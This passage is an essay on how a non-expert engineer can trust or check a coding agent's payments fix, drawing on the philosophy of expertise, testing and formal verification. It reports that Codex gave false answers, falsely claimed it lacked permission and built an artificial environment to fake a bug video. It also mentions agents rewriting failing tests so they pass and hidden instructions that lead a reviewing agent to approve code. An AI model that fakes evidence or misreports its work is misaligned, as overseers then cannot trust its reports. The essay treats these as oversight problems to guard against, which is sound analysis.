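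The long-term design of a codebase is harder to judge than any of these. Suppose an agent proposes splitting the payments service into a dozen smaller services to make it easier to change later. It will take years to see whether changes do get easier. If they become slow instead, the cause may be the design, but it may also be staff turnover or the growth of the product. Experienced engineers disagree about such designs even afterwards, and someone who has to approve the proposal this week must judge it without those results.

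### Partial experts

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral experts are of no use to anyone, because anyone who can recognise one doesn't need one. Nguyen replies that the same argument would imply that trained musicians can't benefit from each other's advice, yet he is a trained musician and regularly asks others for advice. Cholbi's mistake is to divide people into complete novices and complete experts, when most people who want advice are somewhere in between.

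Nguyen gives six cases of people in between who find good advisers, and three of them have close parallels in software:

- A friend quickly reaches conclusions that take the narrator a month, so he defers to her in an emergency. Similarly, an agent may write in ten minutes what the engineer would have written herself in a day.
- An academic adviser keeps producing arguments that the narrator recognises as better than his own once he has heard them. An agent may likewise keep finding bugs that the engineer missed but can confirm as soon as she sees them.
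- The narrator knows that he misjudges what is racially offensive, so he trusts a friend whose moral judgment he has found sound elsewhere. In the same way, the engineer may trust the agent's locking because its request handling is good.

The adviser's case shows how someone can use only his own judgment to rank another person above himself, by noticing who keeps thinking of the better argument first. The blind-spot case is less encouraging for the engineer because it relies on the assumption that people who are good at one part of morality tend to be good at the other parts. Coding agents have uneven abilities, so the same assumption about their coding is risky.

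### Runaway echo chambers

The pessimism that Nguyen keeps is about people whose judgment is bad to begin with. On an island, we choose advisers by using the same abilities that we want them to improve. Someone with fairly good judgment will choose good advisers and get better. Someone with bad judgment will choose bad advisers, who will confirm their mistakes and add new ones. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and says that people are in danger of one when:

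1. they rely on other experts to check and reinforce their own abilities and beliefs;
2. they use those same abilities and beliefs to evaluate the experts; and
3. nothing independent of their own abilities would reveal a failure.

This can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest, and listening to everyone equally is not an easy way to escape it. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which that policy gave good results only if people's confidence matched how often they were right. Otherwise, it spread the most deeply entrenched beliefs.

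An engineer with poor taste in software design could get into this position with a coding agent. She picks the agent whose designs she likes best, tells it to follow the style of her existing code, and asks it to review the result. When it approves, she becomes more confident in her taste, and the new code becomes part of the code the agent imitates next time. Outages and missed deadlines provide some independent check, but she could blame them on other things for a long time.

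Independent checks are also less useful if people start copying each other too early. Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated a community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, some with more random error than others. The scientists also predict the tosses, and all of them can see how accurate everyone's past predictions have been. A scientist's confidence in a hypothesis $H$ at time $t$ is

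$P_t(H) = (1 - c)\,P^{s}_t(H) + c\,P^{e}_t(H)$

where $P^{e}$ is what she concludes from her own evidence, $P^{s}$ is the average view of the scientists she chooses to listen to because of their records, and $c$ is the weight she gives to her own evidence. Huang compared this community with one in which scientists ranked each other by their records but formed their beliefs alone. The scientists who listened to each other ended up with *less* accurate beliefs, and their community was worse at recognising its real experts, because it settled too soon on the opinions of a few members.

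Huang's simulation gives an engineering team a reason not to adopt the opinion of whichever colleague made the best early guesses about a new agent. If several engineers keep their own records for a while, they are more likely to notice if the early guesses were lucky. The simulation doesn't show how little skill a novice needs, though, since everyone in it can learn from the coin.

### Lasting disputes and routine work

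Levy's hard cases are disputes that have gone on for years, with skilled people on both sides and sometimes an industry paying to make the evidence confusing. He accepts that novices can use a record when it is plain enough, and says that this is why disputes with plain records tend not to last. Much of an agent's routine work produces results this plain. If the engineer asks for a form that accepts European dates, she can type one in and see whether it works. She doesn't have to decide which authority to trust, and nobody is paid to confuse her about the result. A long run of such results gives her a starting point for trust that she can check herself, which Levy says novices lack in his hard cases.

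Experts have no lasting dispute about the locking scheme either, but that is less reassuring than it sounds, because none of them has looked at it. A specialist could probably find an expired-lock problem in an afternoon, though, and specialists don't disagree about whether an expired lock can let a second request through. The engineer still has to trust the specialist she hires. But if most of the people she might reasonably hire would give her the same answer, she can choose quite badly among them and still get good advice.

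Levy's argument applies much more strongly to the proposal to split up the payments service. If a senior colleague objects to the agent's design, each side can name successful companies that did things its way and explain away the failures. An engineer who backs the agent because it answered every objection would be relying on the kind of evidence that Guerrero says a coach can manufacture. Training could have a similar effect if the people who rated the model's answers couldn't tell a good design argument from a fluent one.

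## The view that the work can be checked instead of the worker

A supervisor may be able to check the program a coding agent writes instead of judging the agent. Optimists and pessimists about indirect evidence both assume that she has to judge the agent. If checking a program is much easier than writing one, she could accept good work and reject bad work regardless of the agent's record or whether she has any reason to trust it.

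### Hard to find, quick to verify

To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, a person with a pencil would have to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed only at the 23rd prime, 83. Anyone given the answer "83 and 97" can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows very quickly as the numbers get larger. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that a computer can check the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. The person checking doesn't need to know where the factors came from, because the multiplication is just as convincing whether a mathematician or a lucky child supplied them.

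Jan Leike (2022) argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Leike, then at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do most of the research on making AI safe while people evaluated the results. One of his examples is NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP includes problems no computer can solve quickly. He also points out that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and that shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one.

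His most interesting evidence comes from a machine-learning conference where separate committees judged the same papers. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree on 62.5%, so the reviewers did somewhat better than chance. They did so with about 1% of the effort of writing the papers, since a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12 hours in total.

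Leike also gives exceptions. Shoppers can't test nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and many supplements don't contain what their labels promise. He adds that work designed to deceive an evaluator may be much harder to judge, and that finding a hidden flaw in code that seems too dangerous to run could be harder than rewriting the code from scratch.

John Wentworth, who doubts that companies can buy expertise they can't recognise, argued in "Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General" (2022) that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. The problems in NP are a biased sample because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but no procedure can determine for every program whether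 it stops.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, replied that people who receive a program they can't judge can send it back and ask for a clearer one. He thinks most people's confidence in checking comes from everyday experience. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth answered that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Checking gets hard when someone has to rule out a problem for every possible input, or when an adversary is trying to hide one.

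Christiano's best point is that a fault is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it. He looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people wouldn't notice faults that were too subtle for anyone to recognise, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that such faults are rare.

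Both arguments apply to the payments service. The engineer can replay one timing of retries and see whether it charges the customer twice, but she can't replay every timing. A second agent that looks for faults could therefore help her, even if she trusts it no more than the first, because she can confirm each fault it finds. But if it stops finding faults, she still can't confirm that every timing is safe.

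She can also take Christiano's advice and send the scheme back. Many payment processors let a shop attach a unique reference to each order, and reject a second charge with the same reference. If her company's processor does this, the agent could replace most of its locking with a reference number. She could read about this guarantee in the processor's documentation and test it, although she would have to notice if the processor keeps references for only a day.

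### Watching the program run

The simplest check is to use the program and see whether it does its job. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* calls this functional correctness and recommends it wherever possible. It compares someone evaluating a stronger AI to a student marking the teacher's solution. The student may do better by looking at results, since it is easier to see who won a game of chess than to tell whether one move was good.

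The engineer can make a purchase, cut the connection, press "pay" again and look at her card statement. She can then look at the trial on live traffic. If a fault affects a proportion $q$ of payments, independently of each other, the chance that $n$ payments all go well is

$(1 - q)^n$

Suppose the old bug affected one payment in 1,000, and the trial has covered 5,000 payments without a double charge. If the bug were still there, the chance of seeing no double charges would be only about 0.7%, so she has excellent evidence that the agent has fixed it. But suppose the new scheme has an expired-lock fault that affects one payment in a million. The trial would have a 99.5% chance of coming out clean despite that fault, so the clean result is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. She would need about three million payments for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

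The engineer also has to look in the right place. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program that charges a customer twice doesn't crash, and it may send a receipt for each charge. To find the bug, someone has to know that one order should produce one charge, and compare the list of orders with the list of charges. The engineer can do this better than a concurrency specialist who has never seen the company's accounts.

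### Running tests

A test runs the program on a chosen case and compares the result with the right one. Anyone can see whether a test passed, and the engineer can rerun the agent's tests herself, but choosing the cases is much harder.

The payments bug shows why. In simplified form, each request to the old code took two steps. It checked whether the order already had a charge, and if not, it charged the card and recorded the charge. The steps of two requests can happen in six orders. In two of these, one request finishes before the other starts, so the second finds the charge and stops. In the other four, both requests check before either charges, and the customer pays twice.

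Suppose the agent writes 200 tests, and each sends a payment, waits for the reply and then sends the retry. The tests may use different cards, currencies and amounts, but they cover only the two harmless orders and never trigger two simultaneous retries. All 200 would pass on both the old code and the new code.

The engineer can discover this without understanding locks by running the new tests on the old version. If they all pass, they can't detect the bug she asked the agent to fix. But a test that fails on the old code may still miss faults in the new scheme. Real requests also take many more than two steps. The steps of two ten-step requests can happen in $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ orders, and those of three such requests can happen in more than five trillion.

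Nobody can write that many tests by hand, so some teams have computers generate test cases at random. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the software engineer Dan Luu describes Centaur, a processor company that worked this way and where he spent a decade. Centaur did no code review by default and had almost no handwritten tests. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests at all times, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu is therefore very comfortable shipping code that no human has reviewed.

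Centaur is probably the best evidence that checking results can replace reading code. But it had about 20 test engineers for about 20 designers, and it treated testing as a career equal to design. The company had moved much of its expertise into testing, and most software companies have far less expertise there.

Luu finds that agents don't fill this gap by themselves. People who care about quality tend to rate the tests agents write by default between worthless and marginally useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Agents can also write programs that generate random tests, and for most projects these find real and often serious bugs within minutes. But as of June 2026, the agents missed cases that a person would have included even in a hurry, and they needed a user who could say how to vary the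 inputs.

The payments engineer could give some of that direction. She can state the rule that no order may have more than one charge, and ask for a program that sends thousands of retries at random moments and checks the rule after each run. She knows that the bank sometimes takes thirty-one seconds to answer, so she can also ask it to simulate slow replies. She might not think of switching off a server in the instant between charging a card and recording the charge, which a specialist would probably try first.

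Her rule is also incomplete, because a service that never charged anybody would satisfy it, and so would one in which two requests waited for each other forever. She needs a second rule, that every valid payment eventually goes through, but she can't tell from the test results that it is missing.

### Proving code against a specification

Formal verification can cover every case at once. Someone writes a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do, in a mathematical language. For the payments service it might include

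$\text{charges}(o) \le 1 \quad \text{for every order } o \text{ and every timing of requests}$

Someone then writes a proof that the program satisfies the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies it step by step. The proof may be very hard to find, but checking it is mechanical, like checking the factors of 8,051.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a proof checker makes the reliability of the proof's author irrelevant. If a language model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Until recently, this took too much labor for most companies, since verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new interest in proofs to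 AI coding, which reduces the work of writing them and leaves people with less understanding of their own programs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far, a project with the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. In some cases it had to fix bugs before the proof could succeed. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No supervisor could read that much, but a proof checker can check the proofs without anyone reading them.

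The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by using small programs to feed random inputs into each library. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these test programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). There are far more such inputs than any computer could try one by one.

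The proofs don't show that the libraries give the right answers, so an image library that turned every photograph into a black square could pass. The proofs also don't cover code that the 239 entry points never reach, or computers that differ from the proofs' model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. The test programs are single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time. A proof of this kind would not catch the double charges, because the old payments code never crashed and its fault appeared only when two requests ran at once.

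Proofs can establish security properties as well as the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove such properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone steals the current keys. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of checked proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a mathematical description of the processor's instructions. An expert can read those lines instead of the proof, which is about 250 times longer, but a non-expert can't.

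#### Proofs of the wrong thing

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a program that passes verification but is wrong. The program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be zero or more. The program always returns 0, which is wrong for the list 5, 3, 7, but the checker accepts the proof because 0 satisfies the specification.

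They also measured how often a program can count as "verified" without any check that its result is correct. They reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed only basic things, such as that the program would finish. Most of the programs did work, and about 93% of all attempts passed the ordinary tests, but the acceptance rate wasn't evidence of that.

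Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which forces every proof to refer to a specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may explain many of these failures, though errors in translating the programs or in the tests could have caused some.

Reading a specification takes training, but the engineer can partly check one by trying it on examples. Vempaty and colleagues used Post2Exe, a method that turns the specification into a program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Only 41% of the programs that had passed both the proof checker and the tests also passed a set of checks that included this one. For the payments service, the engineer could write down a few short histories: a customer pays once, a customer pays twice, a customer presses "pay" and nothing happens.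 She knows which of these are acceptable, so if the specification allows the third, she has found the missing requirement without reading any mathematics.

A plain-language statement of the property also helps. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a blockchain's payment rules and states the main result in one sentence: any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay at least its fees. A non-expert can judge whether that guarantee is worth having, but needs an expert to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing. The proof was about a model of the system, and a model can omit the details that cause a failure.

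Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this their main warning in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such proofs, and are enthusiastic about using AI to find bugs this way. They describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had an AI model translate a software toolkit into formal languages and got 16 proposed bug fixes, some for timing faults. But they say that such a run doesn't yet show that the code is correct, and that the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is otherwise very optimistic about proofs, but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it.

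In the payments example, a proof improves on asking the agent to list the conditions under which its scheme is safe, because the checker won't accept a proof that needs an unstated assumption. But an assumption may be hard to spot. If the mathematical model leaves out server crashes, for instance, there will be no line stating that servers never crash. To notice the omission, she would need to know that crashes belong in the model.

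So she might do better to spend the $1,000 on having an outside specialist work on the specification rather than review the code. A review covers one version of the locking scheme, while a good specification would still be useful after the agent had rewritten the scheme ten times, as long as the company's requirements and the bank's behaviour stayed the same.

### A healthcare platform built without line-by-line review

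The best account of a non-expert relying on such checks over a long period is *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026). They interviewed a woman with no formal training in software engineering who had used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, and compared her account with six months of project records. The platform helps with note-taking, scheduling and payroll. She couldn't have written it herself, and she couldn't realistically control it by reading all of its code.

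She approved a plan before each change. One agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a separate agent reviewed the result without seeing the first agent's conversation. She then tried the change on a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. The agents couldn't access real patient data or release anything themselves.

This worked well for anything she could see, such as a page or a scheduling form, but the clearest failures involved things she couldn't. Several monitors meant to watch the backups checked only that certain steps had happened, not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate from only the checks that had returned a result, so if ten of 100 checks never started and the other 90 passed, it would show 100%.

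In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as failed, and its repeated automatic attempts to repair the job disrupted the practice's operations. In the payments service, a similar monitor might treat a slow bank reply as a failed charge and send the charge again.

The operator got better at judging her checks. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. She had failures recreated on purpose to see whether the tests caught them, which is the same idea as running new tests on old code. Ferris and Bonilla also found that her accumulated checks covered 69 of 84 items in four public security standards, which nobody had consulted when creating the checks. This is surprisingly good for someone without training, though the agents may have learned the standards from their training data.

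The study covers one person and one platform, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim that her methods reduced defects or made the platform secure. It does suggest that she could manage without following the code, as long as she knew what was observed in each check and how much she could conclude from it. A payments engineer would need the same skill to see that "the lock worked 10,000 times" describes only the lock, and that the number of charges has to come from the bank's records.

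### When the agent supplies the evidence

The checks described so far are most useful if the engineer carries them out herself or can trust whoever does. Often the agent writes the tests, runs them and reports the result, so she is again relying on the agent's report.

Luu describes a case where this went badly. In mid-2025, Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug. Codex first named a change from outside the period in question, which couldn't be right, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, and finally a plausible one. When Luu asked for proof, Codex replied that it had written a test and confirmed the answer.

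Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission and offered a video from an automated browser instead. The video was convincing, showing the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. Luu still felt that something was wrong, tried both versions by hand, and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure.

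Luu didn't feel qualified to write a test for this kind of bug, but could still try the two versions and compare them. Codex controlled what the video showed, so watching it was not the same check, although it looked like one. With a locking fault, the engineer couldn't as easily repeat the demonstration by hand. A log of 10,000 simultaneous retries without a double charge would look the same to her even if the retries had not been simultaneous.

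An agent can also game a check without inventing anything, for example by rewriting a failing test so that it passes. But according to Luu, asking an agent for a video of each bug it reports seems to reduce false reports somewhat. Having other agents examine the video, and separately the code that produced it, reduces them further.

A supervisor can also make sure the agent can't change part of the evidence. She can store the important tests where the agent can't edit them, and run them on a clean copy of the code. In AlphaProof Code, the system accepts a proof only if the checker passes it against an already approved specification, so a prover agent can't succeed by making the specification easier. For the payments service, she can compare the company's orders with the bank's own list of charges, which the agent can't change. The list would expose a double charge whatever the agent reported,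 but only after a customer had paid twice.

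## The view that the less competent party should defer

Some philosophers think that people should often accept what a more competent source tells them, without assessing its arguments or checking its work each time. Defenders of default trust think the engineer may believe her agent's report on the locking scheme unless she has a reason to doubt it. Defenders of preemption think she must first judge that the agent is more reliable than she is, and then let its verdict replace her own reasons.

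### Default trust

The philosopher Tyler Burge defended default trust in 1993 with his Acceptance Principle. According to Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2018), the principle is that a person who understands an assertion has a right to accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this kind of view anti-reductionism, because it treats testimony as a source of justification in its own right. Reductionists think we need other grounds for relying on testimony, such as having noticed that what people told us before usually turned out to be true.

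The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid defended trusting others by default on practical grounds, arguing that people who had to find reasons before believing anything they heard would believe almost nothing. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues from self-trust instead, much as Richard Foley does. We rely on our own memory and perception, although we can't test them without using them. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires us to give their beliefs some weight too.

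Baril's review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* doubts that trusting oneself gives one a reason to trust others with similar faculties. Zagzebski's reason for self-trust is that it avoids conflict within the mind. Baril imagines someone who trusts herself because she will get a cupcake for doing so. The cupcake gives her no reason to trust someone else, however similar that person's faculties are to hers.

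Coding agents resemble the engineer much less than Joe does, and it isn't clear that an agent's report is testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* points out that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack.

Even if Burge's principle covers agents, it doesn't help the engineer much. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) objects that the principle can't separate legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. The principle would give her the same initial right to believe a terrible agent as an excellent one. She also has reason for doubt because she knows agents sometimes misreport their work, as Codex did when it faked a video for Dan Luu.

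### Letting the agent's answer replace one's own

Zagzebski adapted preemption from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about political authority. On her account, an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons on the question rather than being added to them. I should treat a source this way if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working things out for myself. The source doesn't have to be a person, and Zagzebski counts GPS systems as authorities.

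The main argument for preemption is that deferring makes the less competent party right more often. Suppose the engineer and the agent each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about payments code, such as whether a retry can get past a particular check. She is right 70% of the time and the agent is right 90% of the time. If she overrides the agent whenever they disagree, she always ends up with her own answer, so she is still right 70% of the time and gains nothing from asking the agent. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she can expect to be right 80% of the time. If she always defers, she is right 90% of the time.

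To see when overriding would help, suppose also that their mistakes are independent. On average, the 100 questions would divide like this:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer right | 63 | 7 |
| Engineer wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the agent is right on 27 of those. If the engineer overrides it on $r$ of the seven questions where she is right and $w$ of the 27 where she is wrong, the number of correct answers is

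$90 + r - w$

So overriding the agent helps only if she can tell which disagreements she is right about. If she overrides it seven times and is right five times, she gets 93. But if she could reliably find the agent's mistakes by reading its code, she would hardly be a novice about that code.

She might still know which kinds of question she answers better than the agent. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions depend on the company's own arrangements, such as its contract with the bank. She is right on 90% of those and 65% of the others, or 70 overall. The agent is right on 60% of the company questions and 97.5% of the others, or 90 overall. If she answers the company questions and defers on the rest, they get 96 right, and she doesn't have to spot any of the agent's individual mistakes to do this.

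### What a disagreement is worth

The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that a layperson who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgment instead of adopting the expert's view or keeping their own, which loses some true beliefs but avoids some false ones. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that the layperson will still do best by following the expert, including when the expert suspends judgment.

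An engineer can run another check, which is more useful than suspending judgment. In the table, the agent is right on 63 of the 66 questions where she agrees with it (about 95%) and on 27 of the 34 where she disagrees (about 79%). She should believe the agent either way, but she has much more reason to check its answer when she disagrees.

Suppose a faulty change would cost $10,000 and a specialist's review would cost $1,000. The review is worth buying if her confidence in the change is below 90%, so she should buy it when she and the agent disagree and skip it when they agree. If she had ignored her own opinion, she would have been exactly 90% confident every time and unable to tell these cases apart. This seems to me a drawback of strict preemption.

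She needed 98% confidence to skip the review of the locking scheme, and even agreement wouldn't give her that much. So although she should believe the agent, she should still pay the specialist to review the scheme.

### Reasons the agent has not considered

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption, the view that a layperson should set aside her own reasons and rely on the expert's verdict. Grundmann argues that an expert has usually considered all the layperson's evidence and weighed it better, so a layperson who adds her own reasons to the verdict is probably counting them twice or weighing them badly. Grundmann compares her to someone who sees objects that look red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. The colour, however vivid, is no longer a reason to think the objects are red.

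This argument applies only under three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that:

- she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks;
- the expert's judgment rests on something outside the expert's field; or
- the same evidence could support several equally rational answers.

The engineer's situation often fails the first condition, since she knows how slow the bank can be and the agent may not. The proposal to split up the payments service probably fails the third condition, because experienced engineers disagree about such designs.

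The philosopher Adam Elga suggests that a layperson with new evidence should believe what the expert would believe after learning it. The engineer can tell the agent about the slow replies and have a revised answer in minutes, whereas a patient may have to wait weeks to tell a consultant about a new symptom.

Critics of preemption often ask about a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski thinks the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann agrees that the patient can refuse, but only for reasons that the doctor's verdict hasn't replaced, such as what other doctors say. Sounding absurd isn't enough, because true expert judgments can sound absurd. For example, adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator would leave a gap of 1.9 metres between the rope and the ground all the way round, though most people expect almost none.

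Similarly, an agent might tell the engineer that checking twice for an existing charge won't stop the double charges. This may sound wrong to her, but two simultaneous requests can each pass both checks. If the agent instead proposed deleting the records of duplicate charges, she could refuse without knowing anything about locks, because she knows customers would still have been charged twice.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

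The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities". Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that such authorities are possible if authority depends on being better placed to reach the truth rather than on having beliefs. But Lange rejects preemption for them. A system's good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. Lange also thinks AI systems give fewer signs of reaching their limits than human experts do. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis may also be left with no medical reasons.

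Lange proposes a total-evidence account, in which users weigh an AI system's output together with their own reasons. They should defer to a recognised authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system. An agent with excellent results on small, self-contained tasks may have no record on a ten-year-old payments service.
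- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as several earlier locks that expired too soon.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider, like the engineer's knowledge of the bank.

In practice, this view is closer to Grundmann's than one would expect from its name. Both philosophers would have the engineer defer on most questions about locks and speak up about the bank. They differ over a vague doubt that she forms from code the agent has also read. Grundmann would tell her to ignore it, while a total-evidence account lets it lower her confidence. The figures in the table favour the total-evidence account, as long as her doubts add some evidence beyond the agent's answer. If she weighed the two opinions correctly, she would never overrule an agent that is 90% accurate because of her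 own 70% accurate judgment, but she would know when to buy a review.

Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities, because an authority needs sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability and a way for users to notice when to stop deferring. Medical imaging systems come close if they perform a narrow task, have been clinically validated and let clinicians question odd results.

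Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) go further in *Experts or Authorities?* and deny that AI systems can be experts at all. They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems don't have. But in their view, a person who makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority.

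This denial matters little to whether an engineer should rely on an agent's code, for the same reason that people did well to defer to Ramanujan when he gave no proofs. Understanding would matter if it made an agent more reliable on unfamiliar problems, but the engineer could ask how reliable the agent is on those problems without deciding whether it is an expert. The idea of a hybrid does fit the engineer who answers the company questions herself. Together, she and the agent get 96 answers right, which neither could do alone.

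Two frameworks from 2026 add conditions that a high success rate alone doesn't meet. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* requires a system to tell users what to do about its limits, and to keep doing so when they press it for confirmation. If the agent warns that its lock is unsafe when the bank is slow, it should stand by that warning when the engineer asks, "But it's fine, right?" Users must also be able to challenge an output and have the system take their knowledge seriously. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask for demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. They leave aside whether AI systems have justified beliefs, because the effects on people matter either way.

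These conditions are most useful when the engineer knows something the agent doesn't. They would help her find out that the lock depends on a fast reply from the bank, but wouldn't help much with a fault that neither she nor the agent has thought of.

### The end of code review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes the engineering case for deference. In most software teams, a colleague must read and approve each change before it goes in. Monperrus argues that coding agents should take over this job for most changes, for three reasons:

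1. Agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply and quickly than people, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge through the team.
2. Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. People can't keep up with the volume, so they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests.
3. Human review now costs more than it is worth for routine changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and a change often waits more than a day for useful comments.

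The evidence is a survey of earlier work. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. Early language models solved about 1.7% of them, and the best agents now solve more than 80%. But these scores measure how well agents fix known problems, as judged by the project's own tests, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported.

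Monperrus also cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which automated reviewers wrote comments about as good as those of trained people in a significant share of cases. Current agents are much stronger than the models in those studies, so the results probably understate what agents can do now. For the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, Monperrus cites a 2015 paper about Microsoft. That paper predates coding agents by years, so it supports only the weaker claim that human reviewers rarely catch deep faults in logic. If so, a team may lose little protection against such faults when it stops asking people to look for them.

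Monperrus concedes that an agent may silently approve a change when a human reviewer would have admitted to being unsure, and that agents of the same family may share blind spots. As a remedy, Monperrus proposes having several different agents review a change and requiring them to agree. An attacker can also hide instructions in the code that lead the reviewing agent to approve it, a problem that has no complete solution yet.

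People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, and on anything the agents flag as uncertain. The locking scheme is high-risk, so it would come back to the engineer. Monperrus's argument is a good reason for her to stop reading routine changes to error messages, but she would still have to make the decision she is least able to make. Sending the scheme to a specialist makes more sense than asking for her signature, which would add very little.

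### Knowing that the agent is better

The argument for preemption assumed both success rates were known, but the engineer can't observe them directly. For forms and web pages, she could estimate them by counting mistakes. For locks, most mistakes stay hidden, so an agent that is right 60% of the time may look the same to her as one that is right 90% of the time. She also can't rely on the agent's average over other work. If she had deferred to the agent on the company questions because of its overall average, she would have given up her best answers.

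Deference also risks circularity. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then deferring to that authority. If the engineer decides that the agent is good at locks because its locks look right to her, she is relying on the same judgment that, under preemption, she should set aside. She can avoid this by judging the agent's competence on other evidence, such as a specialist's past reviews. But then she has to assess that evidence, which is work that default trust was supposed to spare her.

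A non-expert doesn't always need exact figures to decide whether to defer. If she can only guess about locks, then any agent that beats a coin toss is more reliable than she is, and she should prefer its answer to her own. But an agent can easily do better than guessing without being good enough to handle payments.

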